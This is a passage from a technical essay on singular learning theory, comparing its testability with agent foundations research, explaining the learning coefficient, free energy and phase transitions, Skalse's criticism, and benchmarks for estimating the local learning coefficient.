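Jake Mendel, the first-named author of the LessWrong posts, had co-written a 2023 SLT paper with Murfet, Wei and others on phase transitions in a toy network. Timaeus cited that paper to donors as evidence that its approach worked. Open Philanthropy's *Jake Mendel* gives his starting date there as November 2024, two months before the award. The foundation thus had at least one grantmaker who could follow the mathematics and had published with the people it was about to fund. The database entry names no investigator, so it is unknown whether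 he handled the Timaeus grants, and Open Philanthropy may have begun considering them before he arrived.

### A higher bar for research on agency

Open Philanthropy was much more wary of agent theory in the same guide. Under "Conceptual clarity about risks from powerful AI", it invited some foundational research on agency, such as how to tell whether a system is an agent, which superintelligent minds would remain stable when they reflect on themselves, and whether an AI might store its goals separately from its beliefs. It marked this area with a dagger and wrote that progress in understanding agency had historically been "extremely difficult and divorced from real-world AI systems".

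Open Philanthropy's criteria only partly match the argument that SLT's supporters make. It required theorists of inductive bias to check their claims against real networks, whereas for research on agency it only preferred a connection with experiments. But it also attached the same warning, almost word for word, to proposals for more transparent network architectures. It called the topic "promising in the abstract" but said that its intellectual appeal was "out of proportion to its tractability" and that the foundation might lack the expertise to recognise a good proposal. Researchers can build and test new architectures, so the high bar must have reflected concern about slow progress and doubts about the foundation's own judgement, as well as the lack of experiments.

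Fields where experiments were possible weren't always popular with funders either. Interpretability researchers run experiments all the time, but in *Why I funded PIBBSS*, which explains a different grant, Kidd described a trend among large AI safety funders away from both interpretability and agent foundations.

Open Philanthropy had doubts about agent theory almost from the start of its support for AI safety, which its *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* dates to 2015. In 2016 it gave $500,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the main home of agent foundations, despite what it called strong reservations about MIRI's research. Its technical advisers had reviewed several papers and thought the direction less promising than other work the foundation might support. In 2017 it gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years. One reason for the increase was that a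 well-regarded machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of a single MIRI result, logical induction, which involved no experiments on trained networks.

### Logical induction

In "Logical Induction" (2016), Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors tried to describe good reasoning about mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Standard probability theory is little help because it requires a reasoner to assign probability 1 to every logical consequence of what it already accepts, which no real reasoner can do. Someone who has not calculated the millionth digit of pi may sensibly give a 10% chance that it is a 7, even though the definition of pi determines the answer.

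"Logical Induction" models the reasoner as a market. Each day the market sets prices between $0 and $1 for shares in mathematical sentences. A share is worth $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so the price acts as the reasoner's probability that the sentence is true. A separate process slowly proves theorems, which rule out more and more combinations of truth and falsehood. Traders are computer programs that buy and sell at the market's prices and must choose their trades reasonably fast (in polynomial time). A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never pass a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit.

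Suppose the prices of a sentence and its negation add up to 90 cents every day. A trader can buy one share of each for 90 cents, knowing that exactly one will be worth $1. It makes 10 cents a day at no risk, so its winnings grow without limit. A logical inductor cannot keep making this mistake, so in the long run the two prices must add up to $1.

The same kind of reasoning produces less obvious results. If some fast program can generate an endless list of theorems, one per day, the market eventually prices each theorem close to $1 on its day, even when the proof will not arrive until much later. In effect, the prices reflect a pattern in what is true before the proofs are available. The authors also described an algorithm that computes such prices and proved that no trader of this kind can exploit them.

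"Logical Induction" proves that an object with certain properties exists, so no training run could refute it. Suppose researchers found that a language model's probabilities for a conjecture and its negation added up to 90%. This wouldn't contradict the proof, because nobody had claimed that the model was a logical inductor. It wouldn't even show that the model isn't one, because the guarantees concern the long run, and a model that has been incoherent for any finite time could still become coherent later. Testing the algorithm directly is also hard, because it is far too slow to run on anything of practical interest.

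Someone could still object that the proof behind logical induction contains a mistake, that resistance to polynomial-time traders is the wrong standard for good reasoning, or that the result is sound but irrelevant to building a safe AI system. Experts can argue about the last two objections for years, because no measurement will settle them.

Watanabe's theorems are also proven, so no training run could show them to be false. Alignment researchers made SLT testable by adding the claim that networks trained with SGD behave enough like Watanabe's Bayesian learner for the consequences of his theorems to appear in measurements. Logical induction came with no comparable claim about how existing AI systems behave. SLT therefore has an advantage over agent theory, but that advantage depends entirely on the added claim, which Gleave and Open Philanthropy doubted.

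### Theory for systems that nobody has built

Agent theorists have a serious reply to the complaint about testing. They want to understand systems much more capable than any that exist, so they would not expect today's networks to provide a direct test. Open Philanthropy partly accepted this, attributing some of the distance from real systems to the subject matter.

*Agent foundations*, an August 2025 LessWrong post whose full title calls the field "not really math, not really science", contrasts science, where correct new predictions validate a theory, with mathematics, where theorems need not correspond to anything in reality. Altair (2025) found it hard even to think of how experiments would be relevant to agent foundations. Alan Turing is an encouraging precedent, because he worked out the theory of computation in 1936, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer. But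 Turing is easy to pick in hindsight, and theories that were never applied are harder to remember, so his example doesn't show whether agent foundations will prove applicable.

Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that all the evidence from current models comes from systems below the level he is worried about, and that behaviour could shift suddenly once models pass human ability. He gave a small example from Sparrow, a chatbot project at DeepMind around 2022. The researchers trained the model to answer factual questions and avoid racist statements, and it did fairly well. When they then trained it to write poetry, it readily produced racist poems.

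Irving suggested three ways to learn about systems that do not exist yet. Researchers can study the most advanced models available, design small experiments around a problem they expect to meet later, or model the future system mathematically. These approaches can be combined, so theory about future systems can still draw on evidence. When Irving was at OpenAI, Beth Barnes ran debates between people about physics problems, with a judge who did not know the answers. Dishonest debaters learned to win with arguments so complicated that neither side could find the flaw. After the experiment revealed this weakness, theorists could describe it mathematically, but Irving said they still have no good solution.

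Irving's argument also limits what SLT can gain from being testable. Measurements on present networks can show whether the theory describes those networks. Applying it to a far more capable system assumes that the same regularities still hold, and his worry about sudden shifts applies to that assumption too. Still, a theory that has passed tests on real networks deserves more trust in a new setting than one that hasn't.

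The two groups of theorists have never really been rivals. In its 2024 appeal, Timaeus named Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth, both known for theoretical work on agents, among its endorsers, and Richardson counted their support in the project's favour. They evidently thought SLT worth pursuing alongside their own research, and nothing in either account suggests that they preferred it because their own field could not be tested.

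Resolution now employs people from both traditions. Jeremy Gillen announced in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that he, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni would continue research in the spirit of MIRI's old team. He listed logical induction, a result whose first author is Garrabrant, among the work they wanted to build on. Their first projects concern how minds form concepts, when one agent should trust another, and better foundations for game theory. Gillen argued that engineers in most fields can reason precisely about situations they have never seen, and that AI researchers lack this basic ability.

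Gillen made unusually modest claims for a new team. He said its work was unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrived soon, and that delaying superintelligence was generally a higher priority. He did not want the team's decision to join Resolution to count as an endorsement of everything else there. The team joined partly to see whether AI could speed up its research, and he was not sure how much it would help.

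Coefficient Giving therefore supports an organisation that does the kind of research it had marked with a dagger in 2025. It may not have changed its mind, since it funded Resolution as a whole rather than this team specifically.

Resolution's own argument for funding theory, in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, is that theoretical research has more sources of ground truth than experiments that only try to raise a score. A proof is one such source, because a computer can verify every step. This could matter a great deal if AI systems are to do much of the research, since people would not have to take the systems' word for the results. But a proof checker could verify the theorems of logical induction and Watanabe's theorems equally well, because it only confirms that conclusions follow from assumptions. Researchers still have to measure real networks to find out whether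 the assumptions come close to describing them.

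## What the mathematics predicts about a training run

Most of the measurable predictions for testing Watanabe's theorems on a real network come from the learning coefficient, λ, which describes how much room there is for good parameters around a solution. Together with the loss, λ determines which solutions a Bayesian learner favours and how much data the learner needs before switching from one to another.

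### Simplicity as volume

Neural networks are singular because some changes to their parameters leave their predictions the same. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) gives one condition for a model to be regular, which is that its Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. This matrix measures how strongly the predictions respond to small changes in the parameters, so in a regular model a small change in any direction alters the predictions.

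The learning coefficient, λ, measures how singular a model is near its best parameters. As a small tolerance ε shrinks, the share of all parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε to the power λ. If λ is small, the share shrinks slowly, so nearly optimal parameters are plentiful.

For example, suppose a model has parameters w₁ and w₂, each between −1 and 1, so the possible settings fill a square of area 4. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², it is lowest only at the center. The loss is below ε inside a circle of radius √ε, which has area πε. The power of ε is 1, so λ = 1. In a regular model, λ is half the number of parameters, because each parameter contributes a width proportional to √ε.

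Now suppose the loss is w₁²w₂². It is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so the best settings form a cross. The loss is below ε wherever the product w₁w₂ is smaller than √ε in absolute value, and integrating over the square gives an area of 4√ε × (1 + ½ log(1/ε)). (All logarithms here are natural.) The power of ε is now 1/2, so λ = 1/2. The additional logarithm comes from the point where the two arms cross. In general, the volume shrinks as ε^λ × (log(1/ε))^(m − 1), where m is a whole number called the multiplicity. The cross has m = 2 and the circle has m = 1. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) works through the same cross for mathematicians.

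When ε is 0.0001, the circle covers 0.008% of the square and the cross covers 5.6%. Making ε a hundred times smaller divides the circle's share by 100 but the cross's by only about 7.

λ depends on how quickly the loss rises away from its minimum, as well as on the number of directions in which it changes. Lau and colleagues give the example w₁²w₂⁴, whose minimum is the same cross. Its learning coefficient is only 1/4, because the loss rises so slowly as w₂ moves away from zero. They also interpret λ as roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters when an already small error has to be halved.

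A large network has many solutions. Restricting the volume to a small ball around one of them gives that solution's local learning coefficient (LLC), which lets researchers compare solutions within one network. Researchers can't calculate these volumes by hand for a language model, so they estimate the LLC by sampling parameters near the solution.

### The free energy formula

A Bayesian learner begins with a prior, which assigns some probability to every parameter setting. After n examples, it has multiplied the weight of a setting with average loss L by e^(−nL). Consider a region around one solution. Settings whose loss is much more than 1/n above that of the solution have lost nearly all their weight, while those within about 1/n still count. The volume of the settings that count is roughly (1/n)^λ. The total weight of the region is therefore about e^(−nL) × n^(−λ). Taking the logarithm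 and changing its sign gives the region's free energy:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

The learner puts most of its probability on the region with the lowest free energy. The term nL penalises inaccuracy, and λ log n penalises complexity.

This argument is only a sketch, but Watanabe proved the full result, which includes another term, −(m − 1) log log n, and a remainder that stays bounded as n grows. The proof assumes that the loss is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point, and that the loss varies only to a limited degree between examples. Levine's statement of the theorem also assumes that some parameter setting matches the true source of the data exactly. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives λ/n, with the same λ, as the leading term in a Bayesian learner's error on new data.

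Now compare a simple solution with a more accurate but more complex one. The complex solution's advantage in loss, nΔL, grows in proportion to the data. Its disadvantage in complexity, Δλ log n, grows much more slowly. The learner therefore favours the simple solution at first and the accurate one later. It switches when

n / log n = Δλ / ΔL

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that training might settle on a shortcut, and this rule is the calculation behind that worry. Suppose the intended behaviour has a loss 0.001 lower than a shortcut's but a λ 20 higher. The ratio on the right is then 20,000, and solving for n puts the switch near 250,000 examples.

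| Examples (n) | Penalty on the shortcut for its higher loss | Penalty on the intended solution for its complexity | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 184 | Shortcut |
| 100,000 | 100 | 230 | Shortcut |
| 250,000 | 250 | 249 | Nearly even |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 276 | Intended |

The change, called a phase transition in SLT, is sudden compared with the time leading up to it. The odds between the solutions depend exponentially on the difference between their free energies, so near the switch, each additional 1,100 or so examples multiplies the odds in favour of the intended solution by about 2.7. The learner therefore goes from 99% confidence in the shortcut to 99% confidence in the intended solution over about 10,000 examples, or 4% of the total.

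The exact position of the switch is less certain, because the short formula leaves out constant terms that depend on the prior and on the shape of each region. In the example above, a difference of 10 in those constants would move the switch by about 11,000 examples. The relative effect is much larger with little data. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) applies the formula to a tiny network whose solutions look like regular polygons. For the change from a pentagon to a hexagon, the loss gap was 0.02055 and the λ gap was 1.5, which alone would put the switch near n = 445. Including a constant for the prior raised the paper's prediction to 601.

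Dmitry Vaintrob raises a broader objection in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. The formula becomes exact as the data grow without limit, but networks have so many parameters that the formula's errors could be enormous for any real dataset. It also requires flat directions to be exactly flat. Suppose one parameter, again between −1 and 1, adds only 0.00000001 × w² to the loss. Strictly, this parameter contributes 1/2 to λ. But with a million examples, it changes the free energy of any setting by at most 0.01, so it is effectively free. A real network's learning therefore depends on how the volume behaves at the tolerance its data can resolve, which may differ from the λ in the theorem.

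### What a training run could contradict

If a network late in training resembles a Bayesian learner that has seen more data, several predictions follow, and some are much easier to disprove than others.

The most general prediction is that learning happens in stages, as the network moves from one solution to another. A run in which the loss and λ changed smoothly throughout would be only weak evidence against this, because many small overlapping transitions would also look smooth. By February 2024, Timaeus had loosened the prediction further. Some of the transitions it had found in small transformers were not fast when measured in training steps, so it began to call them "developmental stages".

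Finding stages isn't strong evidence for SLT either, because other theories also predict them. Levine describes a result by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli about deep linear networks, which multiply matrices with no nonlinear functions in between. If the weights start small and the patterns in the data differ enough in strength, gradient descent learns the strongest pattern first and then the weaker ones in turn, so the loss falls in steps. The calculation follows gradient descent directly and doesn't use Bayesian learning.

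A more distinctive prediction is that λ should rise when the loss falls, a pattern that Chen and colleagues call "opposing staircases". A transition in which both fell and stayed down would count against the theory, because a Bayesian learner would have favoured the simpler, more accurate solution from the start. However, the constant terms can produce such a transition when n is small, and gradient descent may take a long time to find the better solution. One counterexample would therefore be weak evidence against the theory, but it would be hard to defend if counterexamples were common.

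Chen and colleagues also derive a prediction about the size of the changes. Under the switching rule, later transitions must have a higher ratio of Δλ to ΔL, so each stage should reduce the loss less per unit of added complexity than the one before it. If the constants are small, a late stage that reduced the loss more per unit of added complexity than an earlier one would contradict this prediction. This test is harder to pass by luck than one that only requires the two curves to move in opposite directions.

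SLT also allows for stages that don't show up on the loss curve. In the example above, the loss changes by 0.001 and λ by 20. A language model's loss fluctuates far more than 0.001 from one batch to the next, so the transition would be invisible on a plot of the loss, though it might be obvious on a plot of λ. If λ jumped only where the loss had visibly dropped, this prediction would have failed, and λ would be of little use for finding stages. It would be equally bad if λ jumped at other times without any change in the network's internal workings. Researchers therefore need an independent way to look inside the network, or they could count any fluctuation in their estimates of λ as a discovery.

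Finally, if two solutions have equal loss, the learner should favour the simpler one, which has the lower λ. This principle is called internal model selection, and *Patterning* (2026) uses it to reason about which algorithm a network will learn. Ignoring constants, the odds in favour of the simpler solution are n to the power Δλ, where n is the number of training examples and Δλ is the gap in λ. With 10,000 examples and a gap of 2, the odds are 100 million to one. To test this, researchers could find a task with two equally good solutions, measure λ for each, and then train many copies of the network. If most copies ended up at the solution with the higher λ, that would count against the theory.

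A rise or fall in λ means little on its own, because SLT is compatible with λ rising while the loss falls and with λ falling while the loss is steady. Researchers have to interpret λ and the loss together, and preferably say in advance which combination they expect.

### Why training might not follow the theorems

All of this assumes that training resembles Bayesian learning. A Bayesian posterior depends only on the data and the prior, but the parameters SGD reaches also depend on where it started and how long it has run.

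The formula's variable is also the number of examples, whereas a training curve plots the number of steps. For a language model that reads new text at every step, the two increase together. But many experiments train a network repeatedly on the same data. For example, Chen and colleagues trained their toy network for 4,500 passes over 1,000 examples. The network went through stages even though the posterior for those 1,000 examples stayed the same throughout, so the stages cannot literally be the Bayesian transitions that the theorems describe.

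Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues address this by proposing that the solutions SGD favors after t steps resemble those a Bayesian learner would favor after seeing some number of examples, which grows with t. They do not specify how fast that number grows. A training run can therefore test the order in which the network should visit solutions, but not the step at which it should move from one to the next.

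One reason to expect Bayesian learning and SGD to resemble each other is that they share the same loss landscape. Chen and colleagues point out that the slope is zero at the singular points where a Bayesian learner concentrates its probability, so gradient descent slows down near them. Both learners are therefore likely to spend time at the same solutions, though they need not move between them in the same way. A Bayesian learner can shift its probability to a distant region without passing through the points in between, whereas SGD has to pass through them and may meet a barrier.

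Chen and colleagues wrote that there is "no *necessary* relation" between Bayesian transitions and transitions in training. They proposed the weaker Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, under which each transition seen in training corresponds to a Bayesian one, but not every Bayesian transition has to appear in training. The change from a pentagon to a hexagon occurred in their Bayesian sampling but never in their training runs. The hypothesis allows for this, so a Bayesian transition that is missing from training cannot refute it.

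Another argument starts from the randomness in SGD. Each batch gives a slightly wrong estimate of the slope, so the parameters move downhill with random kicks. A particle moving this way eventually spends more time in places with lower energy, according to an exact formula. If the loss is treated as the energy, that formula gives a tempered posterior, which is a flatter or sharper version of the Bayesian one. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), the argument requires small steps, batches much smaller than the dataset, and noise that varies only slowly from place to place. The simple formula also requires assuming that the noise is equally strong in every direction or replacing it with its value at equilibrium.

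Predicting only what happens "eventually" is a serious weakness, because a real run may stop or get stuck long before it reaches equilibrium. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) found good agreement between its Bayesian theory and ordinary training, but only after filtering out runs that had got stuck at poor solutions. That is a reasonable way to study the other runs, but anyone predicting what a particular run will do has to account for the possibility that it gets stuck.

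*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) notes that an earlier mathematical treatment of SGD by Mandt and colleagues assumed bowl-shaped minima. SLT exists because networks don't have such minima, so this result cannot justify applying SLT to SGD.

### Recent attempts to connect the two

Hennick and De Baerdemacker tried to model training without assuming a bowl-shaped loss. They observed that late in training a network's weights spread out more slowly than in an ordinary random walk, and compared this to a fluid seeping through porous rock. In their model, λ describes how much low-loss space there is, and a second quantity describes how much of it SGD can reach. They derived a local steady state for SGD that is a tempered Bayesian posterior, adjusted for regions SGD cannot easily reach.

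Their derivation assumes large batches, long runs and a λ that is roughly constant within the area considered, which they note tends to hold away from phase transitions. The result therefore applies best between transitions, when the network has stabilized. It supports using Bayesian tools to study a stage of training, but it gives little information about the transitions themselves and doesn't explain why one stage should follow another.

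Martin Larsson, a mathematician at Carnegie Mellon University, obtained a more rigorous result in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026). He studies what noisy gradient descent does after it reaches zero loss, when there is no slope left to follow. He groups the zero-loss settings by their λ and multiplicity, and derives how the parameters should move within each group as the learning rate becomes very small. The parameters can leave a group only for a more singular one, usually with a lower λ, and the pull towards such a group grows without limit as they approach it.

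For example, the loss w₁²w₂⁴ is zero on a cross formed by the lines w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 0. On the arm where w₁ = 0, λ is 1/2 except at the centre, and on the other arm it is 1/4. Larsson's analysis of losses of this form suggests that a network starting on the first arm will wander until it reaches the centre, then stay on the second arm permanently. Since the loss is the same everywhere on the cross, this movement depends on noise. The noise pushes the parameters slightly off the cross, and the shape of the surrounding slopes then makes them drift along it.

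This gives a mechanism for one of SLT's predictions, the preference for lower λ at equal loss, without assuming that the learner is Bayesian. But Larsson assumes noise of equal strength in all directions, which real SGD doesn't have, and an analytic loss, which excludes networks with ReLU neurons. He derives a candidate for the limiting motion but does not prove that the process converges to it, or that the movements within the different groups join up into a single path. His process also starts at zero loss, so it cannot be used to test whether λ rises as the loss falls during the rest of training.

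That larger question was still open in September 2026, when Levine included it in a list of problems for mathematicians. Levine also described a problem with the definition of λ. The LLC is defined at a local minimum, where no nearby setting has a lower loss. But in a deep linear network, each plateau lies near a saddle point, where some directions still lead downhill. The settings on the downhill side all have a lower loss than the saddle, so they fall within any tolerance, however strict, and their volume does not shrink to zero. The usual definition therefore fails on the plateaus where researchers want to use it. The estimation software still produces a number there, but mathematicians have not settled what it means. Levine asks for a definition that works at saddle points, and for a proof or disproof that the new quantity rises as the loss falls.

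Researchers who use SLT have found a way to work without knowing whether SGD behaves like a Bayesian learner. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the surroundings of each point on the training path as a separate "local Bayesian model", using a prior that keeps the samples close to that point. λ then measures the landscape around a checkpoint, and it can be informative however the network got there. But predictions of how λ will change next still depend on SGD behaving like a Bayesian learner, and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes SLT as only "conjecturally related" to the stages seen in SGD.

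### Skalse's criticism

In November 2023, a few weeks after Timaeus launched, the alignment researcher Joar Skalse published *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* on LessWrong. He had attended the SLT summit that June and had earlier worked on why neural networks generalise. His main complaint was that SLT does not explain this, although its supporters often wrote as if it did.

Skalse accepted that a Bayesian learner eventually favours solutions with low λ, but denied that these solutions must be simple in the ordinary sense or likely to make good predictions. That depends on how the model turns parameters into functions, and SLT's main theorems apply to almost any way of doing this, including in models that generalise badly.

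To illustrate this, he described a model with 15 parameters that learns polynomials up to x⁴. The constant term is a single parameter, the coefficient of x is a product of two parameters, and so on up to x⁴, whose coefficient is a product of five. Given the single data point (1, 1), most people would guess the function is the constant 1. Skalse argued that λ is lowest for x⁴, because there are many ways to change five numbers without changing their product.

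This example does not work. To represent either function exactly, all five coefficients must have the right values. Each requirement adds 1/2 to λ, however many parameters are multiplied to give the coefficient, just as the cross had a λ of 1/2. The total is 5/2 for both functions, and the multiplicity slightly favours the constant. Daniel Murfet replied at the time that he wasn't sure which function had the lower λ, but he agreed that some model of this kind must exist. One such model is a³ + bx⁴, with parameters a and b. Its λ is 1 when the true function is the constant 1, but only 2/3 when it is x⁴, because the loss rises very slowly as a moves away from zero. With plenty of data, this model's expected error is therefore lower when the true function is x⁴ than when it is the simpler constant, so Skalse's general point still holds.

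Murfet answered that λ measures how hard it is to refine nearly correct parameters within a particular model, and was never meant to measure the complexity of a function in itself. He then separated two puzzles. The first is how a model with far more parameters than data can generalise at all, which he thought SLT came close to solving, apart from questions about finite data, SGD and the theorems' technical conditions. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise well on real data. He said existing results were "far from resolving" it, and Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism.

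Murfet still thought that SLT had made progress on the second puzzle. Watanabe's theorems express a model's expected error in terms of its lowest achievable loss and two related quantities, λ and the singular fluctuation. Explaining why networks generalise would therefore require explaining why all three are low for networks trained on natural data. Skalse agreed that this was real progress but preferred to study directly how networks turn parameters into functions.

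Others in the discussion defended SLT. Liam Carroll, who had written a series of posts introducing the theory, called the polynomial example "quite pathological" and expected λ to be related to ordinary simplicity in real networks. Skalse expected this too, but said it was an additional assumption that SLT had not proved. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, attributed the disagreement to a gap between what people want explained and what SLT currently covers. He also suggested that Skalse's own approach could count as part of learning theory for singular models.

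Skalse proposed instead that far more parameter settings produce simple functions than complex ones, and that SGD behaves roughly as if it picked at random from the settings that fit the data. This would explain generalisation without algebraic geometry, but it has the same gap as SLT because it also depends on SGD resembling random sampling. Skalse did not consider the gap serious, since experiments had found SGD and random sampling to be similar. Another commenter thought it mattered much more than people realised, citing networks that learn modular addition (adding numbers that wrap around, as on a clock) but sometimes memorise the answers instead of finding the general rule. Skalse replied that a Bayesian learner would also give memorisation some probability, and asked whether it happened more often in practice than the theory predicted, which researchers could settle by counting.

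Skalse also argued that classical theory already explains why models generalise when they have unlimited data, so a theory about that limit adds little. This is too strong, because SLT gives the rate at which a Bayesian learner's error falls, λ/n, and a rule for when the learner should change solutions. Unlike the classical formulas, neither depends only on the number of parameters. But it is fair to ask whether the rate and the rule hold for realistic amounts of data, which the theorems don't establish.

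Murfet conceded most of the central criticism and accepted that some writing about SLT had misled readers. Later theory has not answered the criticism either. Levine wrote in 2026 that nothing in SLT guarantees that the favoured solution carries out the intended behaviour rather than a shortcut that looks the same on the training data. This matters for safety because even if researchers could show that a network had found the solution with the lowest λ, they would still have to find out what that solution does.

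It weakens the predictions about stages much less. Those predictions take the loss and λ of each solution as given and describe how a learner should move between solutions, so they don't require low-λ solutions to be sensible. Murfet said in the same discussion that he now saw the value of SLT in understanding phase transitions and the emergence of structure, rather than in the puzzle of generalisation. Skalse agreed that SLT would probably be useful there.

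## Tests where the right answer is known

Researchers need reliable estimates of λ to test SLT's predictions on a training run, because a poor estimate could produce a false finding or hide a real one. Mathematicians have worked out the exact λ of a few models, so researchers can check their estimates against those values.

### How the estimator works

Lau and colleagues proposed the standard method for estimating λ in 2023. It starts at a trained parameter setting, w*, and measures how much the loss rises on average when the parameters vary randomly near w*. If many nearby settings are also good, the loss rises little and the estimated λ is low.

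The wandering follows a procedure called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). At every step, the program works out the slope of the loss on a small batch of examples and moves the parameters a little downhill, as in training. It also pulls them back towards w* with a penalty that acts like a spring, and adds random noise to each one. After many steps, it averages the losses along the way and calculates

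λ̂ = (n / log n) × (average loss − loss at w*)

where n is the number of examples and the hat marks an estimate.

The multiplier n / log n comes from the balance between the slope and the noise. If we ignore the spring, the sampler visits a setting with probability proportional to e^(−xn/log n), where x is how far the setting's loss is above the minimum. If the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum is proportional to ε^λ, the average extra loss is λ × (log n)/n, and multiplying it by n / log n gives λ.

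With a million examples, the multiplier is about 72,000, so an error of 0.001 in the average loss changes the estimate by 72.

Watanabe proved in 2013 that a formula of this kind is correct on average as the data grow without limit. His proof assumes exact sampling within a fixed region, whereas SGLD samples only approximately and is kept nearby by a spring-like pull instead of a boundary. Lau and colleagues conjecture that a pull of suitable strength leaves the answer unchanged, but they have not proved this or established which strengths are suitable.

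### Settings that can mislead

Researchers have to choose several settings before they run the sampler, and most of them can push the estimate in either direction.

| Setting | If it is too small | If it is too large |
|---|---|---|
| Step size | The sampler barely leaves w*, so the estimate is too low | Numerical errors raise the estimate or crash the run |
| Spring strength, γ | The sampler may slide to a solution with lower loss, which can make the estimate negative | The spring drowns out the loss, so the samples no longer reflect the landscape |
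| Number of steps | The loss is still rising when the run ends, so the estimate is too low | The run wastes computing time |
| Burn-in (early steps left out of the average) | Low early losses drag the average down | Few samples remain |

Lau and colleagues found that the step size mattered most. To choose it, they used a check from an older sampler, MALA, which calculates a probability of accepting each step and rejects steps that numerical error has probably spoiled. SGLD accepts every step, but the same probability can still be used to detect such errors. They aim for an average acceptance probability between 0.90 and 0.95. They also plot the loss during sampling and wait for it to flatten, because even a slow upward slope can mean the estimate is far too low.

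The spring's strength, γ, is harder to set because there may be no single correct value. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* estimated λ repeatedly for the same trained model, changing only the sampler's settings. The estimate varied log-linearly with γ and did not settle on one value over the range tested. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) argues that the size of the region around w* sets the scale of the measurement, much like a microscope's magnification, and recommends measuring at several scales to see which features persist.

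Vaintrob's objection to relying on the λ in the theorem matters in practice because an estimate describes the loss landscape at one scale. Two studies that used springs of different strengths may therefore not be measuring the same thing.

### Deep linear networks

*Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient*, the first version of Lau and colleagues' paper, recovered the true λ only for models with two parameters, according to Furman and Lau's *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024). For a network with about two million parameters, repeated estimates agreed with one another, but nobody knew whether they were right. Furman and Lau set out to test the accuracy of such estimates on larger models where the true λ is known. LTFF, one of Timaeus's early funders, also supported Furman during the work.

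They used deep linear networks. Such a network can only compute what a single matrix can, but its loss landscape is singular. The smallest example multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. If the right output is always zero, the loss is proportional to w₁²w₂², and the best settings form the cross from the earlier example. In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published a formula for λ in deep linear networks of any depth. For a network with two layers of 100 × 100 weights that should always output zero, the formula gives 3,750, whereas half the number of parameters is 10,000.

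Furman and Lau generated random networks in six size classes, from about 1,000 parameters to about 100 million. They created training data from each network's own outputs, so w* was guaranteed to be a perfect solution. They reported results for 545 networks, 54 of them in the largest class. The estimates were close to the true values across the whole range and remained accurate when SGD had to find a solution first. Furman and Lau plotted the errors for each size class but did not state an average.

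These were good results for a method that relies on several unproven shortcuts, but they depended on careful tuning. Between the smallest and largest classes, Furman and Lau reduced the step size 25-fold and raised the number of steps from 10,000 to 50,000. Some runs still diverged because every network in a class had to share the same settings. They also wrote that having theoretical values to compare against gave them "strong feedback" on their procedures, but researchers who study a language model don't have that feedback.

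The comparison was also mismatched, because Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest λ among all the perfect solutions, whereas Furman and Lau measured λ at a randomly chosen one, where the true value could be higher. They expected the two values to be close but did not know whether they were.

Two smaller tests used ReLU networks, for which no exact λ was available. In one, SGLD and MALA gave nearly identical estimates on a small network with 100 to 100,000 examples. MALA uses all the data at every step, so their agreement suggests that SGLD's small batches do little harm, though it doesn't show that either estimate was correct.

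In the other test, Furman and Lau applied the doubling trick with scaling factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, and the estimate stayed the same. But they had adjusted the sampler's step sizes by hand to match each factor. In practice nobody would know the right adjustment, so the sampler would have to learn it.

Finally, Furman and Lau tracked deep linear networks during training. The estimated λ jumped each time the loss dropped and the network learned another independent part of its task, as SLT predicts. To avoid Levine's problem of defining λ at saddle points, they replaced the correct answers with the network's own current outputs. Every checkpoint then fits these new targets perfectly and has a well-defined λ. But this λ is for a slightly different loss from the one SGD was reducing.

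### A stricter benchmark

In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) removed the mismatch in the earlier comparison by building deep linear networks whose λ at the chosen solution is known exactly. They tested five samplers at the most singular solutions, which have the lowest λ, in networks of up to 100 million parameters. They also tested them at more typical solutions, but only in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters, because the exact calculation becomes too slow beyond that.

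Plain SGLD did worse than the earlier results had suggested. It was accurate at typical solutions but consistently underestimated λ at the most singular ones. Some step sizes brought its average error there close to zero, but a significant fraction of runs at those step sizes diverged.

The best sampler was a version of SGLD that uses RMSProp, which adjusts each parameter's step size according to the recent size of its gradients. It was accurate over a wider range of step sizes and more often ranked solutions correctly, though it tended to overestimate λ at typical solutions. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) also found RMSProp better on deep linear networks and narrowed down its sampler settings by looking for ones that reproduced the known λ.

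RMSProp's failures are also easier to notice. When the step size is too large, its estimates become obviously wrong, often far above half the number of parameters, the highest value λ can have. Hitchcock and Hoogland also tried both samplers on parts of a four-layer language model, where plain SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate estimates with no obvious warning. This is a problem for earlier studies that used plain SGLD, since a plausible estimate doesn't mean that the sampler was working.

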